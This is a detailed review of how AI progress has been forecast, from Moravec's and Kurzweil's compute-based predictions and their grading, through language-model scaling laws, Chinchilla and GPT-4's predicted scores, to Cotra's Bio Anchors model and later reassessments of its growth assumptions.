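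Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, objected that these examples were a biased selection, because many AI researchers had avoided chess, vision and speech, thinking computers were too slow for them. Those researchers worked on problems where they thought the obstacle was how much a program knew, and faster computers might do little for those. Moravec conceded that other obstacles would appear if a few researchers suddenly received enormously powerful computers, but he still thought that computing power determined the pace of progress at the time.

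His adviser at Stanford, John McCarthy, had long held almost the opposite view. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a note in McCarthy's files, warns that the ideas of the day might not produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, and that existing computers might be enough if programmed well. Armstrong and Sotala argue that hard work and money are fairly predictable but insights are not, so anyone who forecasts AI from computing power has to show that AI needs no new insight. They found that forecasters often skipped this step.

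Deep Blue's match against Kasparov was weak evidence for Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue's special chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, one-thirtieth of that estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about one-thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, and counted the match as confirmation. But he had no independent measurement of that fraction, so he could have explained a machine ten times faster or slower almost as easily.

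Most of Moravec's forecasts of what machines will be able to do are not due yet. Some readers take a heading in *Mind Children* about human equivalence in 40 years as a forecast of human-level AI by 2028, though the passage under it is about computing power. The book seems to predict that machines will surpass people in every important way in about 50 years, around 2038. In *Rise of the Robots*, a magazine article, Moravec predicted a robot with human intellect by 2040. He also predicted that by 2010 there would be mobile robots as big as people, with abilities like a lizard's, that could dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage. Robot vacuum cleaners were on sale by then, but general household robots were not.

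Moravec did better on the order in which abilities would arrive. He compared computing to a flood that had covered arithmetic and was reaching chess and theorem-proving. Movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction were on the highest peaks. AI became good at mathematics long before it could do housework. However, he expected intelligence to grow from the bottom up, through robots that repeated the stages of animal evolution. The general-purpose systems of the 2020s instead learned mainly from text, and could hold a conversation before they could reliably clear a table.

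Those systems appeared at about the time when cheap hardware was reaching Moravec's figure for the brain. The timing fits his method, but developers trained the systems on thousands of expensive chips running for months, not on $1,000 computers. His figure is the speed needed to run a mind and does not include the total number of operations needed to train one. He foresaw that large factory computers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own, would do the training, but he never added their work to the forecast. Bio Anchors later made the amount of computation needed for training the main quantity in its forecast.

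The philosopher Nick Bostrom also started from estimates of the brain's processing power. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), he argued that superhuman AI would arrive in the first third of the 21st century, which ends in 2033.

### Kurzweil's accelerating curve

Moravec noticed that the doubling time had been shrinking, but his dates did not depend on its shrinking further, while Kurzweil's did. Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns" holds that better technology speeds up the invention of still better technology, so the rate of growth keeps rising. Such growth curves upwards even on a logarithmic chart.

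In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. This gave 20,000 trillion calculations a second for the brain, 200 times Moravec's figure. He predicted that $1,000 would buy that much computing power by 2019. Reaching that level from the 500 MIPS that Moravec gave for researchers' machines in 1998 would have taken 25 doublings in 21 years, or one every ten months.

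The RTX 2080 Ti could do 13 trillion operations a second, which fell short of Kurzweil's forecast by a factor of about 1,500. It could do about 108 trillion in the less precise arithmetic that AI programs often use, which was still short by a factor of nearly 200. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, Kurzweil was 15 to 21 years too early. But 108 trillion is slightly more than Moravec thought a brain needed. Whether $1,000 bought "a brain's worth" of computing in 2019 therefore depends on whose estimate is used, while there is much less room for argument about the number of calculations per second.

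Dan Luu, a programmer who has graded many futurists' predictions, blames Kurzweil's errors on how he fitted his curves. In one chart of chip technology, Kurzweil combined data for silicon chips with one much older point from before silicon. The old point came from a slower trend, so it pulled the left end of the fitted curve down and made the right end turn upwards. Luu recalls that engineers at the time widely expected the fastest growth to be temporary. Clock speeds, which had driven much of the gain in performance, did stop rising a few years later.

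Kurzweil applied the same reasoning to life expectancy. In 2001 he wrote that it was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would be rising by more than a year every year. Luu puts the actual annual gain at the time at about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 years worldwide. The trend was also closer to a straight line than to an exponential. By 2016 Kurzweil had moved his date for an annual gain of more than a year to 2029.

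Kurzweil's most famous date for AI is also 2029. He expects a computer to pass the Turing test by then, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. Armstrong and Sotala use this as an example of a prediction that can be checked without reinterpretation, but the result will depend on the test's rules. Language models have already passed five-minute versions, but Kurzweil's 2002 bet on the date with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor requires hours of questioning.

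### Grades from 7% to 86%

Kurzweil has made enough predictions for people to score him like an exam candidate, with very different results.

| Who graded | Statements | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 | 86% correct or "essentially correct" |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172, about 2009 | 42% true or weakly true, 46% false or weakly false |
| Youtopia volunteers | Kurzweil's statements about 2009 | 30% true or weakly true, 57% false or weakly false |
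| 34 assessors | 105, about 2019 | more than half strongly wrong |
| Luu | a list on Wikipedia | 7% correct |

In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Armstrong had volunteers grade the 172 statements from *The Age of Spiritual Machines* on a five-point scale from "true" to "false", with "cannot decide" in the middle. A second group, which a colleague recruited through the volunteering site Youtopia, graded them noticeably more harshly. In 2020 Armstrong published a similar exercise for the statements about 2019, and those did worse.

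The graders disagree partly because they used different lists. An article praising Kurzweil's 86% figure cited a Wikipedia list of predictions. Luu checked that list and found that only 7% of the predictions had come true.

Kurzweil was also lenient about dates. His 86% includes 115 predictions that he counted as correct and 12 that were off by a year or two. Without those 12 he would have scored 78%, so most of the gap must have another cause.

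The wording of the predictions probably matters more. Readers who discussed Armstrong's results pointed out that Kurzweil seemed to call a product common once people could buy it, while others expected to see it everywhere. "Computers are embedded in clothing" could mean some clothing or most of it. Kurzweil gave himself the benefit of the doubt, which the volunteers had no reason to do. Some volunteers may also have marked a prediction false because they hadn't heard of a product that did exist.

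The score also depends on how a grader divides up the text. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true, which gave Kurzweil credit for predicting little change. Dividing the text can also lower his score. If three statements depend on a fourth that turns out to be wrong, Kurzweil might count one error where Armstrong's volunteers would count four.

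None of these percentages has a baseline, because nobody asked other people in 1999 to judge the same statements. Armstrong thought even 30% was much better than chance for predictions this specific. Kahn and Wiener's 1967 list has the same problem. A forecaster can raise a score by adding safe predictions or lower it by making bold ones.

The totals also mix claims about hardware with claims about products and society. Kurzweil's curve applied directly only to hardware, but one reader who had graded some of the predictions thought he did better on software. In this reader's view, Kurzweil had overestimated how much hardware and biology would change. Computer chips had not switched from silicon to carbon nanotubes by 2019, but speech recognition worked well and people were using translation apps in conversation. The same reader doubted that anyone in 1999 could have predicted the software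 advances by extending the progress of the speech and translation programs of the day.

Predictions about products depend on more than computing power. Intelligent roads need governments to pay for them, and computers in jewellery need people who want to wear them, but Kurzweil had no measured trend for either. Computing power was hardly relevant to some of his statements about society. He wrote that by 2009 wars between nations would be rare and most conflicts would involve smaller bands of terrorists. Right or wrong, that prediction should be counted as a forecast based on judgement.

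## Scaling laws and the bet on larger language models, 2017 to 2025

Moravec and Kurzweil could estimate how much computing power people would be able to buy, but neither had measured how much an AI program improves with more of it. Researchers at the Chinese company Baidu published an early measurement of this in 2017. In 2020, a team at OpenAI fitted formulas that linked a language model's skill at predicting text to its size, its data and its training compute. OpenAI then spent millions of dollars on a much larger model. It was betting that the formulas would keep working, which the measurements supported, and that better text prediction would bring useful abilities, for which they gave no evidence.

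### Ten times the compute for 11% less error

A language model learns by repeatedly predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a large collection of text. If it gives the correct token a probability of p, its error on that token is −ln p, and its loss is the average of these errors. A model that always gave the correct token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it 25% would have 1.39. A scaling law is a formula for the loss, fitted to measured losses.

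Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. When they spent each amount of compute on a model of the best size for it, the loss followed a power law:

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050

C is the training compute and C₀ is a constant that depends on the text and how it is divided into tokens. Each tenfold increase in C multiplies the loss by 10^−0.050, or 0.89, a reduction of about 11%. Halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute.

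The relationship held over eight orders of magnitude of compute, but the team expected it to end. Text is partly unpredictable, so no model can reach a loss of zero. The team's formulas also contradicted each other at large scale. If the amount of text grew as slowly as the team recommended, the formula for compute would eventually predict a lower loss than was possible under the formula for data. The team estimated that this would happen at roughly 10,000 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations a second for a day), give or take a factor of ten, and described that point as many orders of magnitude away.

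They also said it would be important to find out whether a lower loss led to better performance on useful language tasks, and warned that smooth progress in the loss could hide sudden changes in ability.

### GPT-3 tests the curve

The first big test of the trend was OpenAI's *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, published in May 2020. OpenAI trained eight models of the same design, from 125 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion. These models extended the trend by two more orders of magnitude of compute, and the loss departed from the power law only slightly, if at all. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, which brought OpenAI within a factor of three of the compute at which Kaplan and colleagues, months earlier, had expected their formulas to fail.

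The result deserves credit as a forecast because well-informed people had expected otherwise. The pseudonymous writer Gwern admits in *The Scaling Hypothesis* to having thought that the curves had started to bend and that going beyond 100 billion parameters might be hard to justify. One group of language researchers had noted that doubling the size of the best model raised the score by only 1.5% on LAMBADA, a test in which a model must supply the last word of a passage. They concluded that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude was "not the path forward".

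The record on LAMBADA was then 68.0%. GPT-3 scored 76.2% without seeing any examples, and 86.4% when the researchers showed it a few examples in a fill-in-the-blank format. Scale and the new format both contributed to the gain. With the new format, a version of GPT-3 with 2.7 billion parameters beat the 17-billion-parameter model that had held the record. Someone extrapolating the old scores would have missed the format's effect, because those scores didn't reflect better ways of asking the question.

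According to Gwern, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, the initial consensus among researchers was that the GPT-3 paper was disappointing, because OpenAI had trained a model over 100 times larger than GPT-2 for moderate gains on benchmarks.

### What enthusiasts and sceptics predicted

Gwern drew a much larger conclusion from GPT-3. The "scaling hypothesis" holds that simple neural networks will develop ever more sophisticated behaviour if developers make them large enough and train them on enough varied data, without a new algorithm for each ability. Gwern described OpenAI as making a start-up's bet that this was true, while Google Brain and DeepMind, which had more money, did not believe it. Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, said the ideas already existed and that people had lacked data, compute and "conviction". Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei, four of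 the Kaplan paper's ten authors, later helped to found Anthropic, which made the same bet.

"Conviction" is a fair word for it, because the curve described loss and the founders were betting on abilities. Gwern acknowledged this gap in an imaginary dialogue. Asked whether anyone had predicted quantitatively where GPT-3's new abilities would appear, Gwern answered, "Not that I know of." Asked what larger models would learn, Gwern answered, "I don't know."

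Gwern did project the loss of a future "GPT-4". With 1,000 times GPT-3's compute, the formula fitted to the GPT-3 models gives

2.57 × (3,640 × 1,000)^−0.048 = 1.24

compared with 1.73 for GPT-3, a fall of 28%. Nobody outside OpenAI can score this, because the company has not disclosed GPT-4's training compute and published its loss only on a different kind of text. Gwern thought 28% would be a smaller step than the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3, which had supposedly halved the loss. But that comparison mixed units. Gwern calculated GPT-2's loss with base-2 logarithms, which gave 3.3, while GPT-3's figure used natural logarithms. In natural logarithms GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so the fall was only about 25%, and on somewhat different test texts. The change in ability that had so impressed Gwern therefore came with a fairly small change in loss.

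In the essay, Gwern wrongly called it unlikely that many other organisations would change their research philosophy, let alone start an arms race. Gwern also asked whether GPT-3 would set off a race towards models 100 times the size, trained on video as well as text. The answer given in an editor's note from October 2025 is "Roughly, yes."

The best-known sceptic was the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, published by the magazine Nautilus in March 2022, he argued that predicting words was not the same as comprehension, and that scaling laws were observations that might not last, like Moore's law. He thought the field might already be "approaching a point of diminishing returns", since scaling had begun to falter on toxicity, truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. He argued that progress would very likely require combining neural networks with symbol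 manipulation, the rule-based methods of earlier AI. As evidence he cited a 2021 competition at the computer game NetHack, where a purely symbolic program beat the best neural networks by three to one.

Marcus's claim about reasoning and common sense failed within a year. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense on which people score 95.6%, GPT-3 had reached 79.3%, and OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives 95.3% for GPT-4. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, GPT-4 scored 86.4%, compared with 70.0% for GPT-3.5. By 2026 leading models were outscoring PhD-level experts on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Marcus's claim about truthfulness held up better, because GPT-4 still made up facts.

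Marcus has since defended the essay on other grounds. He told Communications of the ACM that it was about why scaling would not lead to artificial general intelligence. In his newsletter, he wrote that the later shift to reasoning models, which spend more computation on each answer, supported his view that language models alone would not be enough. He did predict in 2022 that developers would need new techniques. But the essay mainly suggested symbol manipulation, and the reasoning models were still neural networks trained on large amounts of data. Whether scale alone would have reached general intelligence is now hard to test, because developers no longer rely on scale alone.

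Marcus also wrote in Fortune (2025) that the power law had seemed to be true "for a while". Later evidence favours the law, at least for models of moderate size. The open research project Marin registered a forecast of the final loss of the largest model in its Delphi series, using a formula fitted to runs with 300 times less compute. The forecast was within 0.2% of the actual loss. That model used 10^23 operations, about a third of GPT-3's total, so the test can't show whether the law still holds for the largest commercial models.

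Another sceptic accepted that the loss would keep falling, but predicted in *Larger language models may disappoint you*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, that GPT-3's successors would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 wasn't. The sceptic expected them to improve at abstract reasoning but remain weak at it, and wrote that "little will come of it". This forecast was wrong about the models' abilities even though it was right about the loss, which suggests that the loss curve alone was not enough to forecast abilities.

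Enthusiasts who relied on judgement had mixed results. Marcus quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who told a conference in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously do better within five years. Six years later, Marcus wrote, not one radiologist had been replaced. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did better. In a 2021 blog post he predicted that computers that could think would read legal documents and give medical advice within a few years. GPT-4 scored in the top 10% on a simulated bar exam in 2023, and people soon used chatbots for both purposes. There is no agreed test of whether the programs think.

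### Chinchilla and the wrong parameter counts

Kaplan and colleagues had also used their formulas to advise developers on how to divide a compute budget, C, between a larger model and more text. They concluded that the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the amount of text as only C^0.27. "Big models may be more important than big data," they wrote. OpenAI followed this advice and trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two for each parameter.

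*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) showed that the advice was wrong. The team trained more than 400 models at DeepMind and found that model size and the amount of training text should grow at the same rate, each as the square root of compute.

| Increase in compute | Size (Kaplan) | Text (Kaplan) | Size (Hoffmann) | Text (Hoffmann) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
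| 10 times | 5.4 times | 1.9 times | 3.2 times | 3.2 times |
| 100 times | 29 times | 3.5 times | 10 times | 10 times |
| 1,000 times | 155 times | 6.5 times | 32 times | 32 times |

DeepMind tested the new rule by training Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, its earlier model of 280 billion parameters. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on four times as much text. It beat Gopher, GPT-3 and a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and Nvidia on a wide range of tasks.

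Anyone who used Kaplan's rule to forecast the size of future models would have greatly overestimated it. In 2020 Gwern guessed from the graphs that models would beat many benchmarks by the time they reached 10 trillion parameters. Under Kaplan's rule, a model that size would need about 250 times GPT-3's compute. Under Hoffmann's rule, with about 20 tokens for each parameter, the best model for that much compute would have only about 800 billion parameters. The forecast could therefore be right about the compute and still overestimate the number of parameters by a factor of 12.

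The loss forecast stayed accurate despite this mistake because the loss isn't very sensitive to the choice of model size. Kaplan and colleagues had noted that a model somewhat larger or smaller than the best one needs only a little more compute to reach the same loss. This also made the error hard to notice, since models of the wrong size still had losses close to the curve.

The correction also removes most of the contradiction Kaplan and colleagues had found in their own formulas. They estimated that when text is the constraint, the loss falls as D^−0.095, where D is the number of tokens. If D grows with compute as C^0.27, this data-limited loss falls as about C^−0.03, too slowly to match the C^−0.050 they predicted. If D grows as C^0.5, it falls as C^−0.048, which is almost fast enough. The breakdown they expected near GPT-3's scale came mostly from giving the models too little text.

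Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, cite earlier work that traced the two teams' different answers to their choices of method. The teams counted parameters differently, and they differed in how they adjusted the training settings for models of different sizes. Such choices matter most for small models, the ones researchers extrapolate from. In their own experiments, Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters. When they tried four combinations of training settings at each size, they could see no law. With 64 combinations the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate.

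*Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt that partly reconstructed the original data, challenged the confidence intervals that Hoffmann and colleagues had reported for their Chinchilla fits.

### The scores OpenAI predicted for GPT-4

With GPT-4, OpenAI tried to forecast an ability as well as a loss. For the loss it fitted a slightly different formula:

L(C) = aC^b + c

The exponent b is negative, and c is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes. OpenAI fitted the formula to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and tested it on internal computer code kept out of the training data. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training run began, without using partial results. The report describes the forecast as highly accurate and shows it on a chart, but gives no figure for the error.

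To forecast ability, OpenAI used HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems. It gave each model many attempts at each problem, took the logarithm of the share that succeeded, and averaged the results. This average followed a power law among models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as good for the others, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest.

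The result was impressive, but OpenAI had chosen favourable conditions. The method works only for problems that every model in the comparison can solve at least once in a large number of attempts. It therefore leaves out problems that small models never solve, the ones people most want to know about. The report contains no advance forecast of GPT-4's overall HumanEval score, which rose to 67.0% from 48.1% for GPT-3.5, or of its jump from the bottom tenth to the top tenth on the bar exam. OpenAI also published the forecasts together with the outcomes, so outsiders cannot verify that it registered them beforehand.

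### Sudden jumps and reversals

In an online discussion, *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline than to Eliezer's*, Gwern argued that a smooth loss curve could hide such jumps because the loss averages over hundreds or thousands of separate skills. Each skill may stay flat, rise quickly and level off, but the average looks smooth because they do so at different times.

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues listed many tasks on which models scored no better than chance until they reached a certain size, then improved rapidly. *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) gives multi-digit arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian as examples. Researchers call such abilities "emergent". If they are common, a dangerous ability could appear in a large model even though no smaller model had shown any sign of it.

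Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that some of these jumps came from how researchers scored the tasks. Suppose a model gets a mark for a sum only if all ten digits of the answer are right. If it has the same independent chance of getting each digit right, its average score is that chance raised to the tenth power.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all ten right |
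|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

If a model's accuracy on individual digits rises steadily from 60% to 99%, it will seem to learn arithmetic suddenly when only whole answers are scored. A researcher who measured accuracy on each digit would have expected the improvement.

This is a good reason to record partial success, and OpenAI's use of average log pass rates follows the same idea. But an accountant needs the whole sum to be right, so forecasters still have to convert accuracy on individual digits into the share of sums that are fully correct. That is easy for arithmetic, but no one knows the equivalent formula for a task like writing a legal brief. Some jumps also have other causes. The International AI Safety Report notes that models became much better at adding large numbers when people prompted them to work step by step, which is a change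 in method rather than scale. It says that researchers still disagree about how unpredictable such leaps are.

Scores on multiple-choice tests are also hard to predict because they depend on the probability that a model assigns to each wrong answer. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) identifies this problem. A model that assigns 30% to the right answer will choose it if the other three have 25%, 25% and 20%, but not if one of them has 50%. Even a perfect forecast of the right answer's probability is therefore not enough to predict the score.

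Patterns across many past results can help predict new ones. In *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023) trained a small neural network on about 56,000 results from BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks. When they tested it on results they had held back, its typical error was below 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it did nearly as well on emergent tasks as on others. But they chose those results at random, so the network had often seen the same model on a similar task. When they held back whole families of models and whole tasks together, the share of the variation it explained fell from 95% to 86%. Larger models were also harder to predict than smaller ones, which suggests that forecasts for the next large model may be less accurate.

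On some tasks larger models did worse, which is called inverse scaling. Researchers ran a prize competition to find such tasks. In one winner, Hindsight Neglect, the model must judge whether a bet was worth taking when the outcome was misleading, for example when someone made a foolish bet and won. Accuracy fell as models grew, which suggested that GPT-4 would do worse still, but OpenAI found that GPT-4 reversed the trend. Treating the falling curve as evidence of a lasting weakness would have been the same mistake as assuming that every rising curve keeps rising.

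### Laws for single tasks, 2025 and 2026

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) tested how often the loss is a good guide to individual tasks by re-examining 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling. Only 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the other 28, scores got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a clear pattern, or had no trend.

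The same task could also behave differently in different studies. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a set of common-sense questions, rose and fell in one study but followed a clean scaling law in another, which used a different number of answer choices. BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in one study because that study's models covered too narrow a range of losses. Lourie, Hu and Cho used data from only two projects, so 39% isn't an estimate for AI tasks in general.

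Developers can forecast better when they hold more of the setup constant. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* reports that a two-parameter formula relates task accuracy directly to compute, as long as the ratio of tokens to model parameters stays fixed. The experiments covered models of up to 17 billion parameters. This helps a company forecast its own next model, but someone forecasting the whole field has to allow for other companies changing their data and methods.

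In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested the usual S-shaped formula for converting loss into accuracy on 66 tasks. They gave it each model's true loss, so every error came from the conversion. The average error was 3.56 percentage points. Errors were about four times as large on model families unlike those used for the fit as on new runs of familiar models. On MMLU, the formula's average error was 3.6 points, compared with 3.9 for guessing the average score from the training data. A neural network trained on past results cut the average error across all tasks to 1.99 points, even though it was not given the future loss.

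Compute is more useful for predicting the best score a model could reach than its actual score. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected results for thousands of models, including many that developers had trained further after the initial run. For each amount of initial compute, they estimated the score that 98% of models would not exceed, then checked it against models released in the following months. On four of six benchmarks, the share of later models at or below the estimate was within two percentage points of 98%, but on hard mathematics problems the best score for a given amount of initial compute kept rising. The main tests covered only amounts of compute that earlier models had already reached, so they show how long the estimates stay accurate but not how well they hold for larger amounts.

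Forecasting is still hardest for tests on which every small model scores close to zero. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) makes such tests easier by giving the models help. This can be the first part of a worked solution, a worked solution with some words hidden, or a stronger model's influence on the choice of each token. With enough help, even small models get some answers right. The researchers then fit one formula that relates score to both compute and the amount of help, and use it to estimate a larger model's score with no help.

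The method was tested on the Delphi models with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Using models trained with at most 10^20 operations, it forecast the score of a model with 1,000 times as much compute to within 3 percentage points of the actual 25.9%. An ordinary scaling law fitted to the same models was 13 points too low. Adding models with up to a tenth of the largest model's compute only reduced that error to 12 points. Across several model families and three benchmarks, the method reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. All these tests used models that already existed. The method also needs worked solutions, which are easy to find for school mathematics but not for most jobs.

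## Bio Anchors and its error, 2020 to 2026

Scaling laws do not show how much compute a milestone such as human-level AI would take. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate that amount. According to *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 review by the blogger Scott Alexander, Open Philanthropy, which probably had most of the money in AI safety, had asked her when human-level AI would arrive.

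Cotra's report, Bio Anchors, estimates when a developer could first afford to train a "transformative model". Many copies of such a model running at once would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her median date was about 2050. By 2026 that date looked too late to many forecasters, but the forecast cannot be scored yet because transformative AI has not arrived. The evidence against it comes from measurements of the report's inputs and from later forecasts.

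### Six guesses at the compute needed

Unlike Moravec, Cotra estimated the total number of operations needed to train a transformative model with the algorithms of 2020. Nobody had trained one, so she took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation had gone into producing it. In a 2022 guide to her 200-page draft, Epoch AI describes her six answers, the "biological anchors".

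The lifetime anchor counts the operations a brain performs between birth and age 32. Cotra thought this was probably too low, because the things people build are rarely as efficient as their natural counterparts. The anchor would also have given AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, a substantial chance of being transformative. The evolution anchor counts every operation that nervous systems have performed since the first neurons. Cotra assumed that about 10^21 ancestors were alive at any time, each with the computing power of a nematode worm.

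Three more anchors start from the brain's processing speed and ask how much training an artificial network of similar power would need:

training compute = operations per subjective second × subjective seconds per example × number of examples

A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second, which is three or four words for a reader. The "effective horizon length" is the amount of data it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. This might be the length of one sentence for a true-or-false question about that sentence, but it could be months for running a business. The number of examples comes from scaling laws. A task with feedback once a day takes 86,400 times as much compute as one with feedback every second, if both need the same number of examples. Cotra considered the horizon her largest source of uncertainty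 and divided it into three ranges.

The genome anchor also uses the brain's speed, but gives the model only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes and assumes a horizon of years.

| Anchor | Median operations | Weight | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% | 5% |
| Network, horizon of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% | 20% |
| Genome | 10^33 | 10% | 30% |
| Network, horizon of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 60% |
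| Network, horizon of 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% | 80% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% | 90% |

Cotra assigned the last 10% to the possibility that every anchor was much too low. The running total roughly shows how the model produces a probability. In a year when a developer could afford 10^33 operations, the chance that this was enough would be about 30%. The real model spreads each anchor over a wide range, so the probability rises smoothly instead of in steps. The total passes 50% at a little over 3 × 10^34 operations, 11 or 12 orders of magnitude (powers of ten) more than GPT-3 used.

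### When could a developer afford it?

To find out how much compute a developer could afford, Cotra projected three trends and combined them:

effective compute = (spending ÷ price per operation) × gain from better algorithms

The last term is there because better algorithms reach the same performance with fewer operations, which has the same effect as buying more compute. Cotra assumed that:

- the price of computation would halve every two and a half years, until it had fallen a millionfold;
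- spending on the largest training run would rise quickly until 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy;
- better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years, up to a limit that differed between anchors.

For each year, the model compares the effective compute a developer could afford with the range of amounts that transformative AI might require. It gave an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. Bio Anchors had the earliest median of five formal models in Epoch AI's later review. The next earliest was 2064, from the model of whole-brain emulation.

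When Cotra released the report in *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that many inputs were uncertain and asked people not to share its main charts widely. She also thought the model overestimated the probability of transformative AI by early dates, because it left out obstacles such as regulation, and underestimated it by late dates, because researchers would probably have found other routes to it by then.

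### Two earlier dates

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra moved her own median to about 2040 and gave a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. She attributed the changes mostly to further thought and conversation, and less to events in the world. Epoch AI therefore lists the 2020 forecast as model-based and the 2022 one as judgement-based.

If transformative AI arrives before 2030, the model's 8% forecast will have a Brier score of 0.85 and Cotra's later 15% forecast will have a score of 0.72. Both scores are poor, but Cotra gave the event almost twice the probability in her revised judgement.

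Cotra's model gave later dates when it used the judgement of superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts. With estimates from the superforecasters in the 2022 forecasting tournament as inputs, it gave a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070 and a 60% chance by 2100.

Tom Davidson extended the model in 2023. In Bio Anchors, spending and algorithms follow their trends regardless of what AI can already do. Davidson added feedback, so that AI that can do part of the work of designing chips and algorithms speeds up progress in both and attracts more investment. In his model, AI goes from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, as Alexander reports in *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*. The extension moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043.

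### What growth turned out to be

In 2025 John Crox checked Davidson's assumptions against Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025. Alexander used the results in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026) to grade Cotra's and Davidson's models. He reports that both forecasters expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, while the measured rate was 10.7-fold.

Both models came close on spending and chip prices, so they more or less predicted the boom in data centres. This part of the forecast relied a good deal on Cotra's judgement that companies would start spending much more before 2025. The largest error was in algorithmic progress. The models assumed that algorithms would become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, but Epoch measured an increase of about three times. Both models also left out the growing length of training runs, which made a smaller difference.

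A simplified example shows how much this matters. Suppose a transformative model needs 10^12 times as much effective compute as GPT-3. At a constant rate of growth,

years needed = 12 ÷ log10(yearly growth)

This gives 22 years at 3.6 times a year and 12 years at 10.7. Starting from 2020, the dates are 2042 and 2032.

The full model gives different dates because its growth rate isn't constant. Spending grows quickly and then slows, and each of the three trends eventually reaches a limit. The requirement is also a range that extends far above 10^12 times GPT-3's compute, with a 10% chance that it lies beyond all the anchors.

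The 3.6 is less certain than the 10.7. Alexander gives the same number for the measured growth of physical compute alone, so he may have confused the two. For Davidson's original model, Crox gives growth by a factor of about 2.5 a year, while Epoch's data at the time showed about 12. Cotra's rates for the years after 2025 also multiply to about 2.5, although she expected faster growth before then. With growth by a factor of 2.5 a year, the example takes 30 years. The growth assumptions may therefore have been further off than Alexander says.

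Alexander also writes that Davidson's model gives a date of 2030 with Epoch's numbers. In Crox's calculation, the new growth rates alone moved full automation of the economy from about 2040, the answer from the original interactive version, to late 2034. To reach 2030, Crox also cut the compute requirement from 10^36 operations to 2 × 10^32. He based the cut on his estimate that AI systems in late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, with 1% to 10% as a reasonable range. He called this the more debatable of his two changes, and it accounts for about half of the shift. The 2030 date therefore rests partly on judgement and isn't an independent measure of how wrong Cotra was.

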